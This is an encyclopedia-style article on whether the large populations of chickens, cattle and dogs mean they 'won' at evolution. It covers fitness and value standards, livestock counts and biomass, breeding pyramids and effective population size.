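# Population size of domesticated animals as a measure of evolutionary success

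## The claim that chickens, cattle and dogs won, and the standards for judging it

People often measure the evolutionary success of domesticated animals by their population size. There are tens of billions of chickens, more than a billion cattle and several hundred million dogs, while perhaps 200,000 wolves remain. From such figures, people conclude that chickens, cattle and dogs did well out of their association with humans, or even "won" at evolution. This conclusion involves evolutionary biology, the study of animal welfare and moral philosophy, and whether it holds depends on how one interprets a large population.

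### The claim as its users make it

The best-known version of the claim is probably the historian Yuval Noah Harari's. In a September 2015 essay, which the website TRANSCEND reprinted as *Industrial Farming Is One of the Worst Crimes in History*, he wrote that if numbers are the measure, "chickens, cows and pigs are the most successful animals ever". His book *Sapiens*, which *Book Review* (2016) quotes at length, attaches a similar condition, calling farming a boon for chickens, cattle, pigs and sheep from a narrow point of view that counts copies of DNA.

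In *Sapiens*, Harari calls cattle one of the most successful animal species ever to exist and, in the next sentence, "some of the most miserable animals on the planet". In another passage, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he goes further and calls the evolutionary success of farm animals meaningless. He compares a wild rhinoceros whose species is close to extinction with a calf that spends its short life in a tiny box, and says that the rhinoceros is probably more satisfied and is no less content for being among the last of its kind. Harari's shorter text *Were animals the main victims of history?* compares 1.5 billion cattle with about 80,000 giraffes and calls the gap between evolutionary success and individual suffering one of the most important lessons of history.

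Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals*, a piece of political commentary, also describes the chicken as triumphing "in Darwinian terms" while most chickens live in crowded and brutal conditions. It argues that the two go together because crowding, which makes the birds' lives worse, is also the cheapest way to support a large number of them.

The journalist Michael Pollan has argued that domestication was a bargain that benefited both humans and animals. According to a set of philosophy course notes, *Pollan's View of Domestication and Domestic Animals as a Mutually Beneficial Exchange*, his evidence is that cows, pigs, dogs, cats and chickens have thrived while their wild counterparts have languished. Wynne (2021), in *The Indispensable Dog*, writes of dogs' "remarkable success" and puts their world population at around 800 million, nearly all dependent on food from people.

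These accounts give different figures. Harari puts the number of chickens at more than 25 billion in one place and 50 billion in another, and his figure of 400 million dogs is half of Wynne's. Wynne ranks dogs as the most widespread large mammal after humans, while Harari ranks cattle there. The figures may differ partly because the number of animals alive on one day is not the same as the number slaughtered in a year, and writers do not always say which they mean.

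### Domestication, fitness, welfare and flourishing

Domestication is a lasting relationship in which a population of another species adapts to living with humans and depending on them, though biologists dispute the details. Under many older definitions, an animal is domestic if people control its feeding, breeding and protection from hazards. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, object that most dogs would fail this test, since between 76 and 83 per cent of them live outside direct human control. They propose that domestication is evolution in response to an environment created by human activity, and that a population is domestic when it cannot sustain itself anywhere else.

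Their proposal conflicts with the usual list of winners. According to Brookshire (2025), it includes populations of dogs and bedbugs but excludes horses and pigs, presumably because both can live and multiply in the wild. The looser definition above includes pigs.

Some authors would instead define domestication as a mutualism, an association in which both partners have higher fitness than they would apart. That definition would settle much of the question in advance, because any domestic animal would by definition have gained. Lord and colleagues reject it because mutual gain is hard to prove. Farming, for instance, gave people more food but also worse teeth and new diseases from their livestock, and no one has shown that the net effect is positive.

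In its technical sense, fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or gene variant to later generations, relative to its rivals. It has little to do with strength or health. Because the contribution is expected rather than actual, two genetically identical hens in identical yards have the same fitness even if a fox happens to kill one before she lays. The philosophers of biology Pence and Ramsey defend this reading of fitness as a propensity, or disposition, to leave descendants. They concede that the traditional measure, the expected number of offspring, faces real counterexamples, and they propose a new mathematical model to replace it.

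The word "relative" causes more difficulty for the claim about chickens. Suppose that 100 birds in a flock of 1,000 carry a gene variant and that, some generations later, 50 birds in a flock of 100 carry it. The variant has gained on its rivals, going from a tenth of the flock to half, even though fewer copies exist. If the flock instead grows from 1,000 to 10,000 and the variant's share stays at a tenth, it has ten times as many copies but has not gained on its rivals. Counting copies of DNA therefore doesn't measure fitness, although the phrase "in Darwinian terms" may suggest that it does.

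A defender of the claim could answer that the relevant rivals of domestic chickens are wild junglefowl, their ancestors, and that chickens far outnumber them. This is a fair reply, but it compares whole lineages instead of variants within a population, and it needs further argument that the two lineages compete for anything. Slow Boring points out that junglefowl are not endangered and still have a large range across Southeast Asia.

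Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. It belongs to individuals, so a species has no welfare beyond that of its members. Flourishing is broader and may include health, freedom and the use of one's abilities as well as pleasant experience. According to Big Think, the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes thinks flourishing should replace head count as the measure of human evolutionary success. He includes health, security, interaction and well-being in it, and he wants to know both how much of it there is and how it is spread across the species. The course notes on Pollan include a similar question about animals, which is whether average welfare might be a better sign of a species' success than the number of its members.

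### Why "success" needs a standard

The biologist Daniel McShea argues in *Evolutionary Success* (2023) that "success" is a value term, and that a value term implies a standard someone has to choose. He rejects the argument that evolution supplies its own standard. According to that argument, natural selection is a competition won by those who leave descendants, so defining success takes no theory of value, just as it takes none to know that success in tennis means winning matches.

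His first reason is that people could use the neutral word "trend", and those who choose "success" instead usually want its favourable connotation. He then imagines a species that expands by squandering resources and destroying its competitors. Most people would hesitate to call it successful even if it kept expanding, and they would hesitate because of values that did not come from selection. He adds that selection is only part of evolution. Even without selection, lineages accumulate accidents and tend to become more diverse and more complex, so "what evolution favours" includes much more than winning.

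McShea then asks where a standard could come from. He considers six possible bases of value listed by the political philosopher Robert McShea: God, reason, nature, the unique individual, culture and human nature. He argues that most of them are no use for this purpose.

God's preferences could serve as a standard only if people had a reliable way to learn them. Reason, in the strict sense of logical entailment, can't supply a standard because, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued, no set of facts entails that anything is good or bad. Nature provides no standard either, since everything that happens is equally natural. If the individual is the standard, success is whatever the speaker thinks it is, and that opinion can change within minutes. Cultural standards are more stable, but a person who equates success with advanced technology has no answer to a culture that values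 simplicity.

The remaining standard is human nature, by which McShea means the wants, preferences and cares that people broadly share despite their different customs. By this standard, a species is successful if people would generally approve of its properties. McShea admits that these shared sentiments are hard to specify and claims only that agreement is possible in principle.

McShea also allows a weaker sense in which nature can set the standard. He accepts saying that nature "values" whatever the evolutionary process tends to promote, as long as the word is not taken literally. Population growth is a standard of this kind. Even then, he doubts that there is a single measure of success. He lists variables that biologists have thought to increase over the history of life, including body size, intelligence, energy use, diversity and resistance to extinction. These can conflict, and nobody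 knows how to weight them against each other. Population size is not on the list, but he mentions it afterwards as one of many other candidates.

McShea's chapter warns against shifting from one standard of success to another, and holds that success by one standard is no evidence of success by another. His example is a writer who treats population growth as the measure of success for most of human history and then counts modern population control as a further success. The writer switched from what evolution promotes to what makes people happy without noticing the change.

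The claim that chickens won at evolution because there are more than 25 billion of them uses a standard of the kind that McShea puts under nature. It does not support the further claim that domestication was good for chickens. Someone who argues that chickens cannot be an evolutionary success because they suffer makes the reverse mistake, using a fact about welfare to deny a fact about numbers. Harari mostly keeps numbers and welfare separate. When he calls the success of farm animals meaningless, he is most sensibly read as saying that numbers are the wrong thing to care about, which is a choice between standards and needs a moral argument.

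McShea's scheme does not fit chickens perfectly, because his human-nature basis concerns what humans approve of, and a hen's life can go badly for her whether or not any human disapproves. He does allow that each species has its own profile of feelings and that values differ with the profile, so one could ask what hens want. But he treats this mainly as a complication for discussions among humans. Welfare, as defined above, is better treated as a separate standard.

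His rule may also seem too strict, because growth in a wild population is often a sign that the animals are finding enough food and avoiding disease. Numbers could then be rough evidence of welfare, even though they do not guarantee it. McShea grants that evolution may sometimes favour happiness, and denies only that it must. But the link between numbers and welfare depends on the animals' own condition limiting their numbers, and it can fail on farms, where a keeper controls food, movement and breeding. Slow Boring gives the example of the gestation crate, a stall too narrow for a sow to turn around in, which is bad for the sow but increases the number of pigs.

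### Longevity, abundance and range

Even with welfare set aside, whether these animals are a biological success depends on the measure. *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (Wilson, 1990), a study of ants, termites and other social insects, distinguishes success from dominance, which the popular claim treats as the same. Wilson defines the success of a clade (a species and its descendants) as how long it lasts in evolutionary time, and dominance as its abundance together with its control over how much of the available biomass and energy it takes.

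By these definitions, the argument from numbers is about dominance. Livestock and pets do well by that standard, since together with humans they make up 94 per cent of the weight of all mammals, according to Lord and colleagues. But "control" describes them badly, because people grow the feed and decide which animals get it. One could argue that humans are the dominant ones.

There is little evidence yet on longevity, because domestic relationships appear in the archaeological record only within about the last 20,000 years. The assessment also depends on which lineage is measured. The lineage comprising junglefowl and all their descendants is much older than farming, so its age cannot be credited to domestication. Domestic chickens alone are a young branch, and if they cannot sustain themselves without people, they will last only as long as people keep them.

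Desmond and Ramsey (2023), in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Human Success*, argue more generally that there is no single measure of species success. Species can do well in different ways, and they mention geographic range, ecological dominance and population size. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, are very successful by range or population and hardly interact with humans. *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, spread over a vast territory and persisted for about two million years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far, but never reached the population density of modern humans. Ranking these two species requires first deciding whether duration or density counts for more, and that decision cannot be made from the biology.

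Desmond and Ramsey also observe that "success" can suggest either living well or having power, and that people easily bring in one of these meanings when they apply the word to a species. Domesticated animals are an unusual case because their numbers guarantee neither. A broiler chicken belongs to one of the most abundant kinds of bird on Earth but has almost no control over what happens to it.

Judging the claim therefore requires answering several questions in order. The first is how many animals there are, and whether the figure is for those alive now or those that pass through farms in a year. The second is which of them reproduce, since an animal slaughtered before it breeds adds to the count but leaves no descendants. The third is whether to compare them with their wild relatives as they are today, or as those relatives would be if humans had left them alone. These are questions of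 fact, or close to it, and together the answers establish what kind of biological success the numbers represent.

The remaining questions are about value. How good are the animals' lives for the animals themselves? If some lives are good and others bad, how should we add them up, and can a very large number of poor lives be better than a small number of good ones? How much is freedom worth to a creature that is well fed and comfortable but under someone else's control? This last question also bears on the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of reproductive success as a measure.

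## Counting the living, the slaughtered and the total weight

The large numbers people quote for domesticated animals come from three measures. Living stock is the number of animals alive at one moment, yearly turnover is the number born or slaughtered in a year, and biomass is the combined weight of the living animals. Chickens outnumber cattle and dogs in both living stock and yearly turnover, but cattle have the largest biomass of the three.

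### Chickens, cattle and dogs

Most world figures for livestock come from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Governments send it their national statistics, and FAO fills gaps with its own estimates. FAO defines a stock as the number of animals present in a country when the count is made, whether kept for meat, milk, eggs, breeding or draught work, a definition reproduced by the statistics website Our World in Data. When a country carries out several surveys, FAO uses the one closest to the start of the year. It records slaughter separately, and its *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) takes that series up to 2024.

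The FAO counted 27.2 billion live chickens in 2023, including 8.4 billion laying hens. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also uses FAO data and puts the number of meat chickens (broilers) slaughtered that year at 76.2 billion. The food news site Green Queen reported a figure of over 73 billion for 2021. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* gives a total of 87.9 billion land animals slaughtered in 2024, about 1.85 per cent more than in 2023.

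These two counts may explain why Harari gives conflicting figures for chickens. His lower figure, 25 billion, is close to the number alive at any one time, while 50 billion matches an older estimate of yearly slaughter, which Thornton (2019) repeats in a World Economic Forum article.

Thornton also gives a living stock of about 1.5 billion cattle, a figure taken from *The Economist*. Far fewer are slaughtered each year, with Green Queen reporting nearly 322 million in 2021. This agrees with the Our World in Data (2024) estimate of about ten a second.

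Nobody takes a yearly world census of dogs. Researchers usually estimate the ratio of dogs to people from household surveys or street counts and apply it to a whole region, so a small error in the ratio becomes a large error in the total. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination* gives a figure of more than 700 million dogs, of which 75 per cent roam freely, meaning they are outdoors without supervision. Many of these dogs belong to a household or a community, and people often feed even the ones without owners.

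A higher estimate of 987 million dogs appears in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). About a quarter of them are in rural China, where the estimate assumes one dog for every 2.9 people. If the true ratio were one to four, the world total would fall by almost 70 million. The website's researchers were sceptical of the figure at first and had trouble tracing its sources. They found that most other published estimates were between 700 and 900 million, and concluded that a billion was plausible but high.

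Dogs outnumber the roughly 200,000 remaining wolves by 3,500 to one on the lower estimate of the dog population and by nearly 5,000 to one on the higher. Chickens have no similar ratio because there is no reliable world total for red junglefowl, which interbreed with village chickens, so it is hard to decide which birds to count. If there were 100 million junglefowl, a number chosen only for illustration, chickens would still outnumber them by about 270 to one. Cattle have no living wild ancestor to compare them with, since the aurochs died out in the seventeenth century.

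### How lifespan connects stock and turnover

Suppose that one chick hatches on a farm every day and that the farmer slaughters each bird at 42 days. Once the farm is running steadily, it holds 42 birds on any given day, although 365 hatch in a year. The general relation is:

living stock = yearly turnover × average lifespan in years

This is exact only for a population of constant size, but it is close enough for broilers, whose numbers grow by a few per cent a year at most. If farmers slaughter 75 billion broilers a year at 42 days old, the number alive at once is 75 billion × 42/365, or about 8.6 billion. If they slaughtered the same number at 63 days, about 12.9 billion would be alive at once, which is 50 per cent more with the same number hatching each year.

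Both inputs are slightly higher in current data than in the 42-day example. Yearly slaughter is about 76 billion, and the American chicken industry reported an average slaughter age of 47 days in 2019. These figures give 9.8 billion broilers alive at once. Rethink Priorities estimates 10.1 billion, partly because it adds the birds that die before slaughter, which it assumes live half as long as the rest. It applies an American trade body's slaughter age and death rate to the whole world, so its estimate will be too low if broilers elsewhere live longer.

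FAO's own stock figures fit this result badly. Subtracting the laying hens from all chickens leaves 18.8 billion birds, nearly twice as many as Rethink Priorities' estimate of broilers. For that many broilers to be alive at once, they would have to live 90 days on average. Some of the remaining birds are breeding stock or young hens that have not started to lay, and some countries report all their poultry as chickens. But part of the gap probably comes from bad data. FAO's 2017 figures implied that broilers in Indonesia lived about 257 days, but they rarely lived beyond 35. In the United States the implied age was about 60 days. One possible reason is that farms standing empty between flocks reported the number of birds they normally hold.

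Adding Rethink Priorities' figure for broilers to FAO's figure for laying hens, with an allowance for breeding birds, gives about 19 billion chickens. The true living stock is probably between that and FAO's 27 billion. The range is wide, but chickens would far outnumber cattle at either end.

The same relation gives rough lifespans for other animals. Dividing 1.5 billion living cattle by the 322 million slaughtered each year gives 4.7 years, which is somewhat too long because some cattle die outside slaughterhouses. For pigs, dividing Thornton's figure of a billion alive by Green Queen's 1.4 billion slaughtered each year gives between eight and nine months.

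If the number of animals alive stays the same, turnover rises when each one lives for less time. Suppose the world's farms have room for 10 billion broilers. About 61 billion pass through in a year if each bird lives for 60 days, and about 122 billion if each lives for 30. By turnover, halving their lifespan makes chickens twice as successful, even though no more of them are alive at any moment and nearly all die before they can breed. Living stock doesn't have this defect, since it gives more weight to animals that live longer, but it can be the same for a few long lives as for many short ones.

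### How the ranking changes

The table below compares five kinds of animal. The weights of cattle and dogs are from Scientific American, and those of the other animals are from Our World in Data or calculated from its percentages. The figures come from different years between 2018 and 2023, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Animal | Alive at one moment | Slaughtered in a year | Combined living weight |
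|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 19 to 27 billion | 76 billion | 30 million tonnes (all poultry) |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 322 million | 420 million tonnes |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.4 billion | about 33 million tonnes |
| Sheep | 1 billion | 600 million | about 44 million tonnes |
| Dogs | 0.7 to 1 billion | no comparable figure | about 20 million tonnes |

Chickens outnumber cattle by more than twelve to one, but the world's cattle together weigh about fourteen times as much as all its poultry. Pigs and sheep have similar living populations, but many more pigs are slaughtered each year because they die younger, while sheep have a somewhat greater total weight. Of these four animals, cattle have the second-largest living population but the fewest slaughtered. Ducks would rank second by slaughter if they were included. According to Faunalytics, people killed 4.2 billion ducks in 2024, more than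 all cattle, pigs and sheep combined.

Biomass also measures a single moment, so it doesn't show how quickly animals pass through farms. The world produced 156 million tonnes of poultry meat in 2025, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Pigs and poultry driving global meat production*. That is about five times the weight of all the poultry alive at one time, which is possible only because farmers replace the birds several times a year.

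### The weight of mammals since 1850

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to track biomass over time. The team essentially multiplied the number of animals of each kind by their average weight. For people, they combined population records with data on height and body mass. For whales and other marine mammals, they used models built on whaling records and population data.

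Wild land mammals were the hardest to estimate. According to Pinnock (2025), *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, the team had historical population estimates for only 37 large species out of about 6,400. It assumed that the biomass of smaller animals had stayed constant since 1850. If small mammals have declined, the true loss is greater than the estimate.

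Greenspoon and colleagues found that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and domesticated mammals combined, which now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a release from the team's own Weizmann Institute of Science, puts wild mammals today at about 60 million tonnes, a fall of 70 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of more than half.

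Marine mammals account for most of the loss. Their total weight fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial whaling, but only about 2 per cent of marine mammal species are recorded as having gone extinct in that time. The total weight of wild land mammals fell from about 50 million tonnes to 20 million. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now.

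The biomass of domesticated mammals grew roughly fivefold over the same period. Pinnock reports that cattle make up about two-thirds of livestock biomass and that their combined weight has quadrupled. Human biomass grew from about 50 million tonnes to 420 million because the population rose from about 1.2 billion to over 8 billion and the average person became about 30 per cent heavier. Biomass can therefore rise when individuals get bigger, even if their number stays the same, and this also applies to livestock that people breed for size.

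Humans and their animals gained about 900 million tonnes while wild mammals lost roughly 140 million, so cattle did not simply take the place of whales and elephants. Our World in Data attributes the growth to energy and materials that wild animals never had, including fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and high-yielding crops.

The historical figures are uncertain, but the present shares of mammal biomass are fairly reliable. Our World in Data's breakdown, which relies on a 2023 study by the same research group, gives humans 36 per cent, livestock and pets 59 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent. That study had population reports for only about 6 per cent of wild land mammal species and estimated the rest with a statistical model. But the species with reports make up most of the weight, and different assumptions would move the wild share by a few percentage points at most.

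Estimates for birds are much less certain. Our World in Data's source estimated the total weight of wild birds by two methods, which gave 24 million and 5 million tonnes, and used the geometric mean, about 11 million. Poultry, at about 30 million tonnes, outweigh wild birds on any of these figures, but the wild share of bird biomass could be anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent.

Wild birds probably outnumber poultry, even though poultry weigh more in total. Older estimates of the wild bird population range from 200 to 400 billion, many times the number of chickens. A more recent estimate is about 50 billion, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion. But wild birds are divided among nearly 10,000 species, so chickens are hundreds or thousands of times more numerous than the average wild species.

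### What the counts leave out

Official slaughter totals appear to exclude the male chicks of the egg industry. These birds can't lay eggs, and they grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries usually kill them within hours of hatching. *Nearly 8 billion male chicks culled per year*, a summary of a Faunalytics report, gives an estimate of 7.83 billion for 2024. The report's model covers 176 countries and assumes that the number of males killed each year in each country is about 91 per cent of its laying flock. For the United States this gives roughly 340 million, against about 320 million implied by official hatchery data, so the model seems reasonably accurate there.

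Including these chicks would raise the yearly total for land animals to almost 96 billion but barely change the number alive at any one time. Even if every chick lived for a full day, only about 21 million would be alive at once, less than 0.2 per cent of the world's chickens.

Some hatcheries now identify the sex of the embryo before hatching and discard the male eggs, a method already used for about 40 per cent of laying hens in the European Union. If every hatchery did this, nearly 8 billion fewer chicks would hatch each year, but the number of hens could stay the same. This would be a serious setback for the species if success were measured by the number of chickens hatched.

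Counting individuals also favours small animals. Rodents and bats make up over 90 per cent of mammals by number, according to Our World in Data, but much less of their total weight. The same pattern holds on farms, where Rethink Priorities estimates that about 230 billion shrimps and 223 billion fish are alive at any time, so each group outnumbers chickens by at least eight to one.

The difference between stock and turnover is especially large for farmed insects. Rethink Priorities' central estimate is 38 billion black soldier fly larvae and mealworms alive at once and 472 billion killed in a year, though the yearly figure could plausibly range from 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. The organisation's central forecast for 2033 is nearly 5 trillion, more than 50 times the number of broilers it expects farmers to slaughter that year. The forecast depends heavily on whether insect farming becomes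 profitable, and Rethink Priorities calls its calculations rough.

Some wild populations are larger still. A common order-of-magnitude estimate for insects is ten quintillion (10<sup>19</sup>) alive at once, or several hundred million for every chicken. Estimates for bacteria are around 10<sup>30</sup>, and a single hen's gut holds more bacteria than there are chickens in the world.

Harari's claim that farm animals are the most successful animals ever by number is therefore false as stated. It is more plausible if the comparison covers only large land animals, or only birds and mammals, compared species by species. People who make the claim probably have a limit like this in mind.

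## Checking whether the animals counted are the ones that reproduce

Most chickens counted in world totals die without reproducing. Farmers slaughter broilers months before they could breed, and a much smaller number of breeding birds produce the next generation. Cattle and dogs are more likely to reproduce, but in some breeds a few males father a large share of the young. Natural selection depends on which of these animals leave descendants, but a head count weights them all equally.

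### What natural selection compares

Natural selection depends on differences in fitness, which is relative and so does not depend on population size. If all 27 billion chickens were genetically identical, none would be fitter than another and selection would have nothing to act on. A large population also does not imply a high rate of reproduction. In any population of constant size, large or small, each female leaves one daughter on average.

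Even counting offspring is not always enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Suppose one line of birds doubles every generation, while another alternates between one offspring per bird and three. Both average two offspring per bird, but after four generations the first line has 16 members (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) and the second has 9 (1 × 3 × 1 × 3).

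Pence and Ramsey's model of fitness deals with such cases by measuring long-run growth. It weights every line of descent an organism might have by its probability and calculates their average growth rate over an unlimited number of generations. This matters for chickens because an organism has zero fitness if all its possible lines eventually die out, however many offspring it has.

Philosophers of biology also disagree about whether fitness belongs to organisms, traits or whole populations. The level matters when judging the success of Holstein dairy cattle. A Holstein bull is successful if he has many descendants, and a gene variant that raises milk yield is successful if a growing share of Holsteins carry it. The breed does well if farmers keep more Holsteins relative to other cattle, and the species does well if cattle as a whole become more abundant or last a long time. One level can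 do well while another does badly. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, but *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* describes two breeds of Belgian red cattle that are under threat because farmers now prefer more specialised breeds.

Some biologists count abundance as part of a species' fitness. Glazier (2026), in *Are All Species Created Equal?*, argues that abundant, widespread species can be considered fitter than rare ones with small ranges, because they are less likely to go extinct and may give rise to more new species. This is probably the best biological argument for using the number of chickens as a measure of their success.

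But large numbers protect a species from extinction only if the animals can replace themselves. Glazier also discusses "sink" populations, in which deaths exceed births and which often persist only because animals arrive from "source" populations elsewhere. A flock of broilers is an extreme sink, since none of its members breed and every new bird comes from outside. By Glazier's reasoning, the survival of chickens depends mainly on the breeding flocks and on the village chickens that reproduce without a company's help.

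### The breeding pyramid of meat chickens

A few companies supply the breeding stock for most of the world's broilers. The European Commission's *The impact of genetic selection on the welfare of chickens* (2016) describes their system as a pyramid, with a small number of pedigree birds at the top and the birds raised for slaughter at the bottom.

Pedigree birds belong to pure lines, populations that a company breeds separately for different traits. Male lines are bred mainly for growth, meat yield and efficient use of feed, while egg production matters more in female lines. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, report that breeders take more than forty measurements of each pedigree bird. The team works for Aviagen, one of the breeding companies.

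The companies told the Commission that details of their birds were commercially sensitive. *Impact of genetics and breeding on broiler production performance* (2019) repeats a 1999 estimate of about 400,000 pedigree birds in 35 to 40 lines. If that estimate still holds, there is one pedigree bird for every 190,000 broilers slaughtered each year.

Some pedigree birds produce the next pedigree generation, and some produce great-grandparents, which are used to increase the number of birds in each pure line. *What is the origin of the chicken*, an article in the trade magazine aviNews, gives a yield of only 23 great-grandparents per pedigree hen.

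The great-grandparents' chicks are the grandparents, and crossing usually starts with them. If the four pure lines are A, B, C and D, breeders might mate A males with B females in one grandparent flock to produce AB males, and C males with D females in another to produce CD females. The AB males and CD females form the parent flock. Their chicks are the broilers, which get about a quarter of their genes from each line. A change in the pedigree birds takes about four years to reach the broilers.

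Crossbred birds tend to be more vigorous, but this advantage weakens after the first cross. A farmer who bred from broilers would also get an unpredictable mixture of the four lines instead of the same product. *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* presents the four-way cross as a way for companies to protect their investment.

Later steps in the pyramid multiply the birds much more than the first. Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2019), in *Salmonella control in poultry flocks and its public health impact*, estimate from 2004 data that a single top-level female could give rise to up to 280,000 broilers, and they expect the current figure to be considerably higher. For laying hens, Groen Kennisnet's *Laying hens breeding program from Hendrix-Genetics* (2024) reports that one pure-line bird leads to 50 grandparents, then 5,000 parents, then 500,000 commercial hens.

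Genes in a male line can spread faster still, probably because each cock mates with several hens at every stage. In an example from the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Opinion on the influence of genetic parameters on the welfare* (2010), one male and ten females in a male great-grandparent line can contribute a quarter of the genes of about 87.5 million broilers in five years.

Few chickens in the American meat industry breed. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Hatchery Production 2025 Summary* (2026), farms received 10.2 billion chicks for meat production in 2025, while the leading breeders planned to place 102 million female chicks in breeding flocks, or one for every 100 meat chicks. Even with one male added for every ten females, about 99 per cent of these birds leave no descendants.

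Most broilers would be able to breed if they lived longer. Breeding hens start to lay at about 24 weeks, according to *Welfare of broilers on farm*, long after most broilers have gone to slaughter.

USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) records 871 million broiler chicks hatching in June 2026, and USDA counted 60.6 million parent hens laying eggs for broiler hatcheries at the end of that month. That is about 14 chicks per hen a month, or roughly 170 a year. Few wild birds produce nearly as many, but all the chicks go to slaughter, so the hen has no grandchildren. By Pence and Ramsey's measure her fitness is zero, and so is that of the grandparents and great-grandparents above her, whose lines end one or two generations later. In the pyramid, only the pedigree birds that produce other pedigree birds have lasting lines of descent.

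Few birds reproduce, even in the pedigree flocks. *Effect of genomic selection and genotyping strategy on estimation of variance components* uses data from the breeding company Cobb-Vantress on one of its pure lines. The company weighed 108,555 birds over ten rounds of selection. Only 76 of the 53,855 males and 674 of the 54,700 females appear in the pedigree as parents, or about one male in 700 and one female in 80. The real shares are probably somewhat higher, because the youngest birds may not have bred yet and others may have had chicks in the multiplication flocks.

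Some countries can lack the upper levels of the breeding pyramid. *Mapping the flow of commercial broiler day-old chicks in Kenya* found only one grandparent farm in the country, which imports its chicks from Europe. The farm sends about a quarter of the chicks it produces to parent farms in Kenya and exports the rest to other African countries. Kenya's 14 parent farms supply 90 per cent of the country's commercial broiler chicks. If the imports stopped and nobody found another way to breed from the existing birds, most of this population would be gone in about three years, regardless of its initial size.

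### Effective population size

Geneticists describe the effect of having few breeders with the effective population size. This is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. When the numbers of breeding males and females differ, the standard formula is:

Ne = 4 × males × females / (males + females)

With 500 males and 500 females, the effective size is 1,000, the same as the head count. With 100 bulls and one million cows, it is 400,000,000 / 1,000,100, or about 400. It is this low because half of every calf's genes come from its father, and there are only 100 possible fathers. Adding another million cows would make almost no difference, but adding another 100 bulls would raise the effective size to about 800.

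Real effective sizes are usually lower, because the formula assumes that all bulls have the same chance of fathering calves. If one of the 100 bulls fathers half the calves and the other 99 share the rest equally, the chance that two calves have the same father rises from 1 per cent to about 25 per cent. This is the same chance as if four bulls fathered equal numbers of calves, so the effective size drops from 400 to about 16. Effective size also falls if the population fluctuates or if breeders keep choosing animals from the same families.

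Researchers can estimate the effective size (Ne) from the rate at which inbreeding increases. *FnR*, which presents software for such calculations, gives the relation Ne = 1/(2ΔF), where ΔF is the increase in average inbreeding per generation. An increase of 1 per cent per generation therefore corresponds to an effective size of 50.

Holsteins are the best-studied example. There are millions worldwide, but *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size* cites pedigree studies that put their effective size at around 100. It attributes the low figure to artificial insemination, which allows farmers everywhere to use the same few elite bulls. *Effect of recent and ancient inbreeding on production and fertility traits* gives a lower estimate of between 43 and 66, based on the DNA of North American Holsteins.

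*The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* gives French Holsteins an effective size of 96 for 2017, which is 0.003 per cent of their head count, and French Normandes an effective size of 87, which is 0.021 per cent. These percentages imply that France had around 3.2 million Holsteins and 410,000 Normandes. The Holsteins were nearly eight times as numerous, but their effective size was only a tenth larger.

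*Opportunities of Genomics* uses the pedigrees and DNA of 6,280 Dutch and Flemish Holstein bulls, whose semen is stored frozen, and reports that the effective size varied between 69 and 102 from 1986 to 2015. The rate of inbreeding rose sharply after 2010, when breeders began choosing animals by their DNA, and reached 1.8 to 2.8 per cent per generation, depending on how it was measured. If those rates continued, they would correspond to an effective size of only 18 to 28.

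There is less independent evidence on commercial chickens because breeding companies keep their pedigrees private. Neeteson and colleagues state that commercial programmes hold inbreeding below 1 per cent per generation, which implies an effective size above 50. As a rough check, if the 76 fathers and 674 mothers in the Cobb-Vantress line had all bred in the same generation, the formula would give an effective size of about 273. These birds were spread over several rounds of selection, so the true value is probably well below that.

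A breed with an effective size of 50 loses about 1 per cent of its remaining genetic variety per generation, or nearly 10 per cent in ten generations. This does not mean the breed is about to die out, but the European Commission warns that the lost variants might have been useful against new diseases or in a different climate. The species as a whole keeps more variety than any one breed or line, since different lines tend to lose different variants, and frozen semen can restore some of what a breed has lost. A large wild population usually has some protection against this kind of loss, but commercial cattle and chickens have much less because so many of them descend from the same few parents.

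### Purebred and free-roaming dogs

Purebred dogs have the same problem as Holsteins. Kennel clubs normally register a puppy only if both its parents are on the breed's register, and breeders decide which dogs mate. In *Population structure and inbreeding from pedigree analysis of purebred dogs*, Calboli and colleagues (2008) studied UK Kennel Club records for ten breeds, going back to about 1970, or roughly eight generations. They estimated an effective size of 40 to 80 for all but two breeds, and found that most breeds lost over 90 per cent of their unique genetic variants within six generations.

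About three-quarters of dogs roam freely and mostly choose their own mates, although people affect which ones reproduce by feeding, sterilising or killing them. A free-roaming male can father many puppies in his neighbourhood, but far fewer than a breeding male whose semen is shipped to thousands of females in other countries. The effective size of a large free-roaming population is therefore probably much higher than that of a breed.

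*High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (Paul et al., 2016) reports that only 19 per cent of 364 free-ranging puppies from 95 litters in India survived to reproductive age. Many wild animals also lose most of their young. That most broilers die before breeding therefore does not by itself show that chickens are an evolutionary failure.

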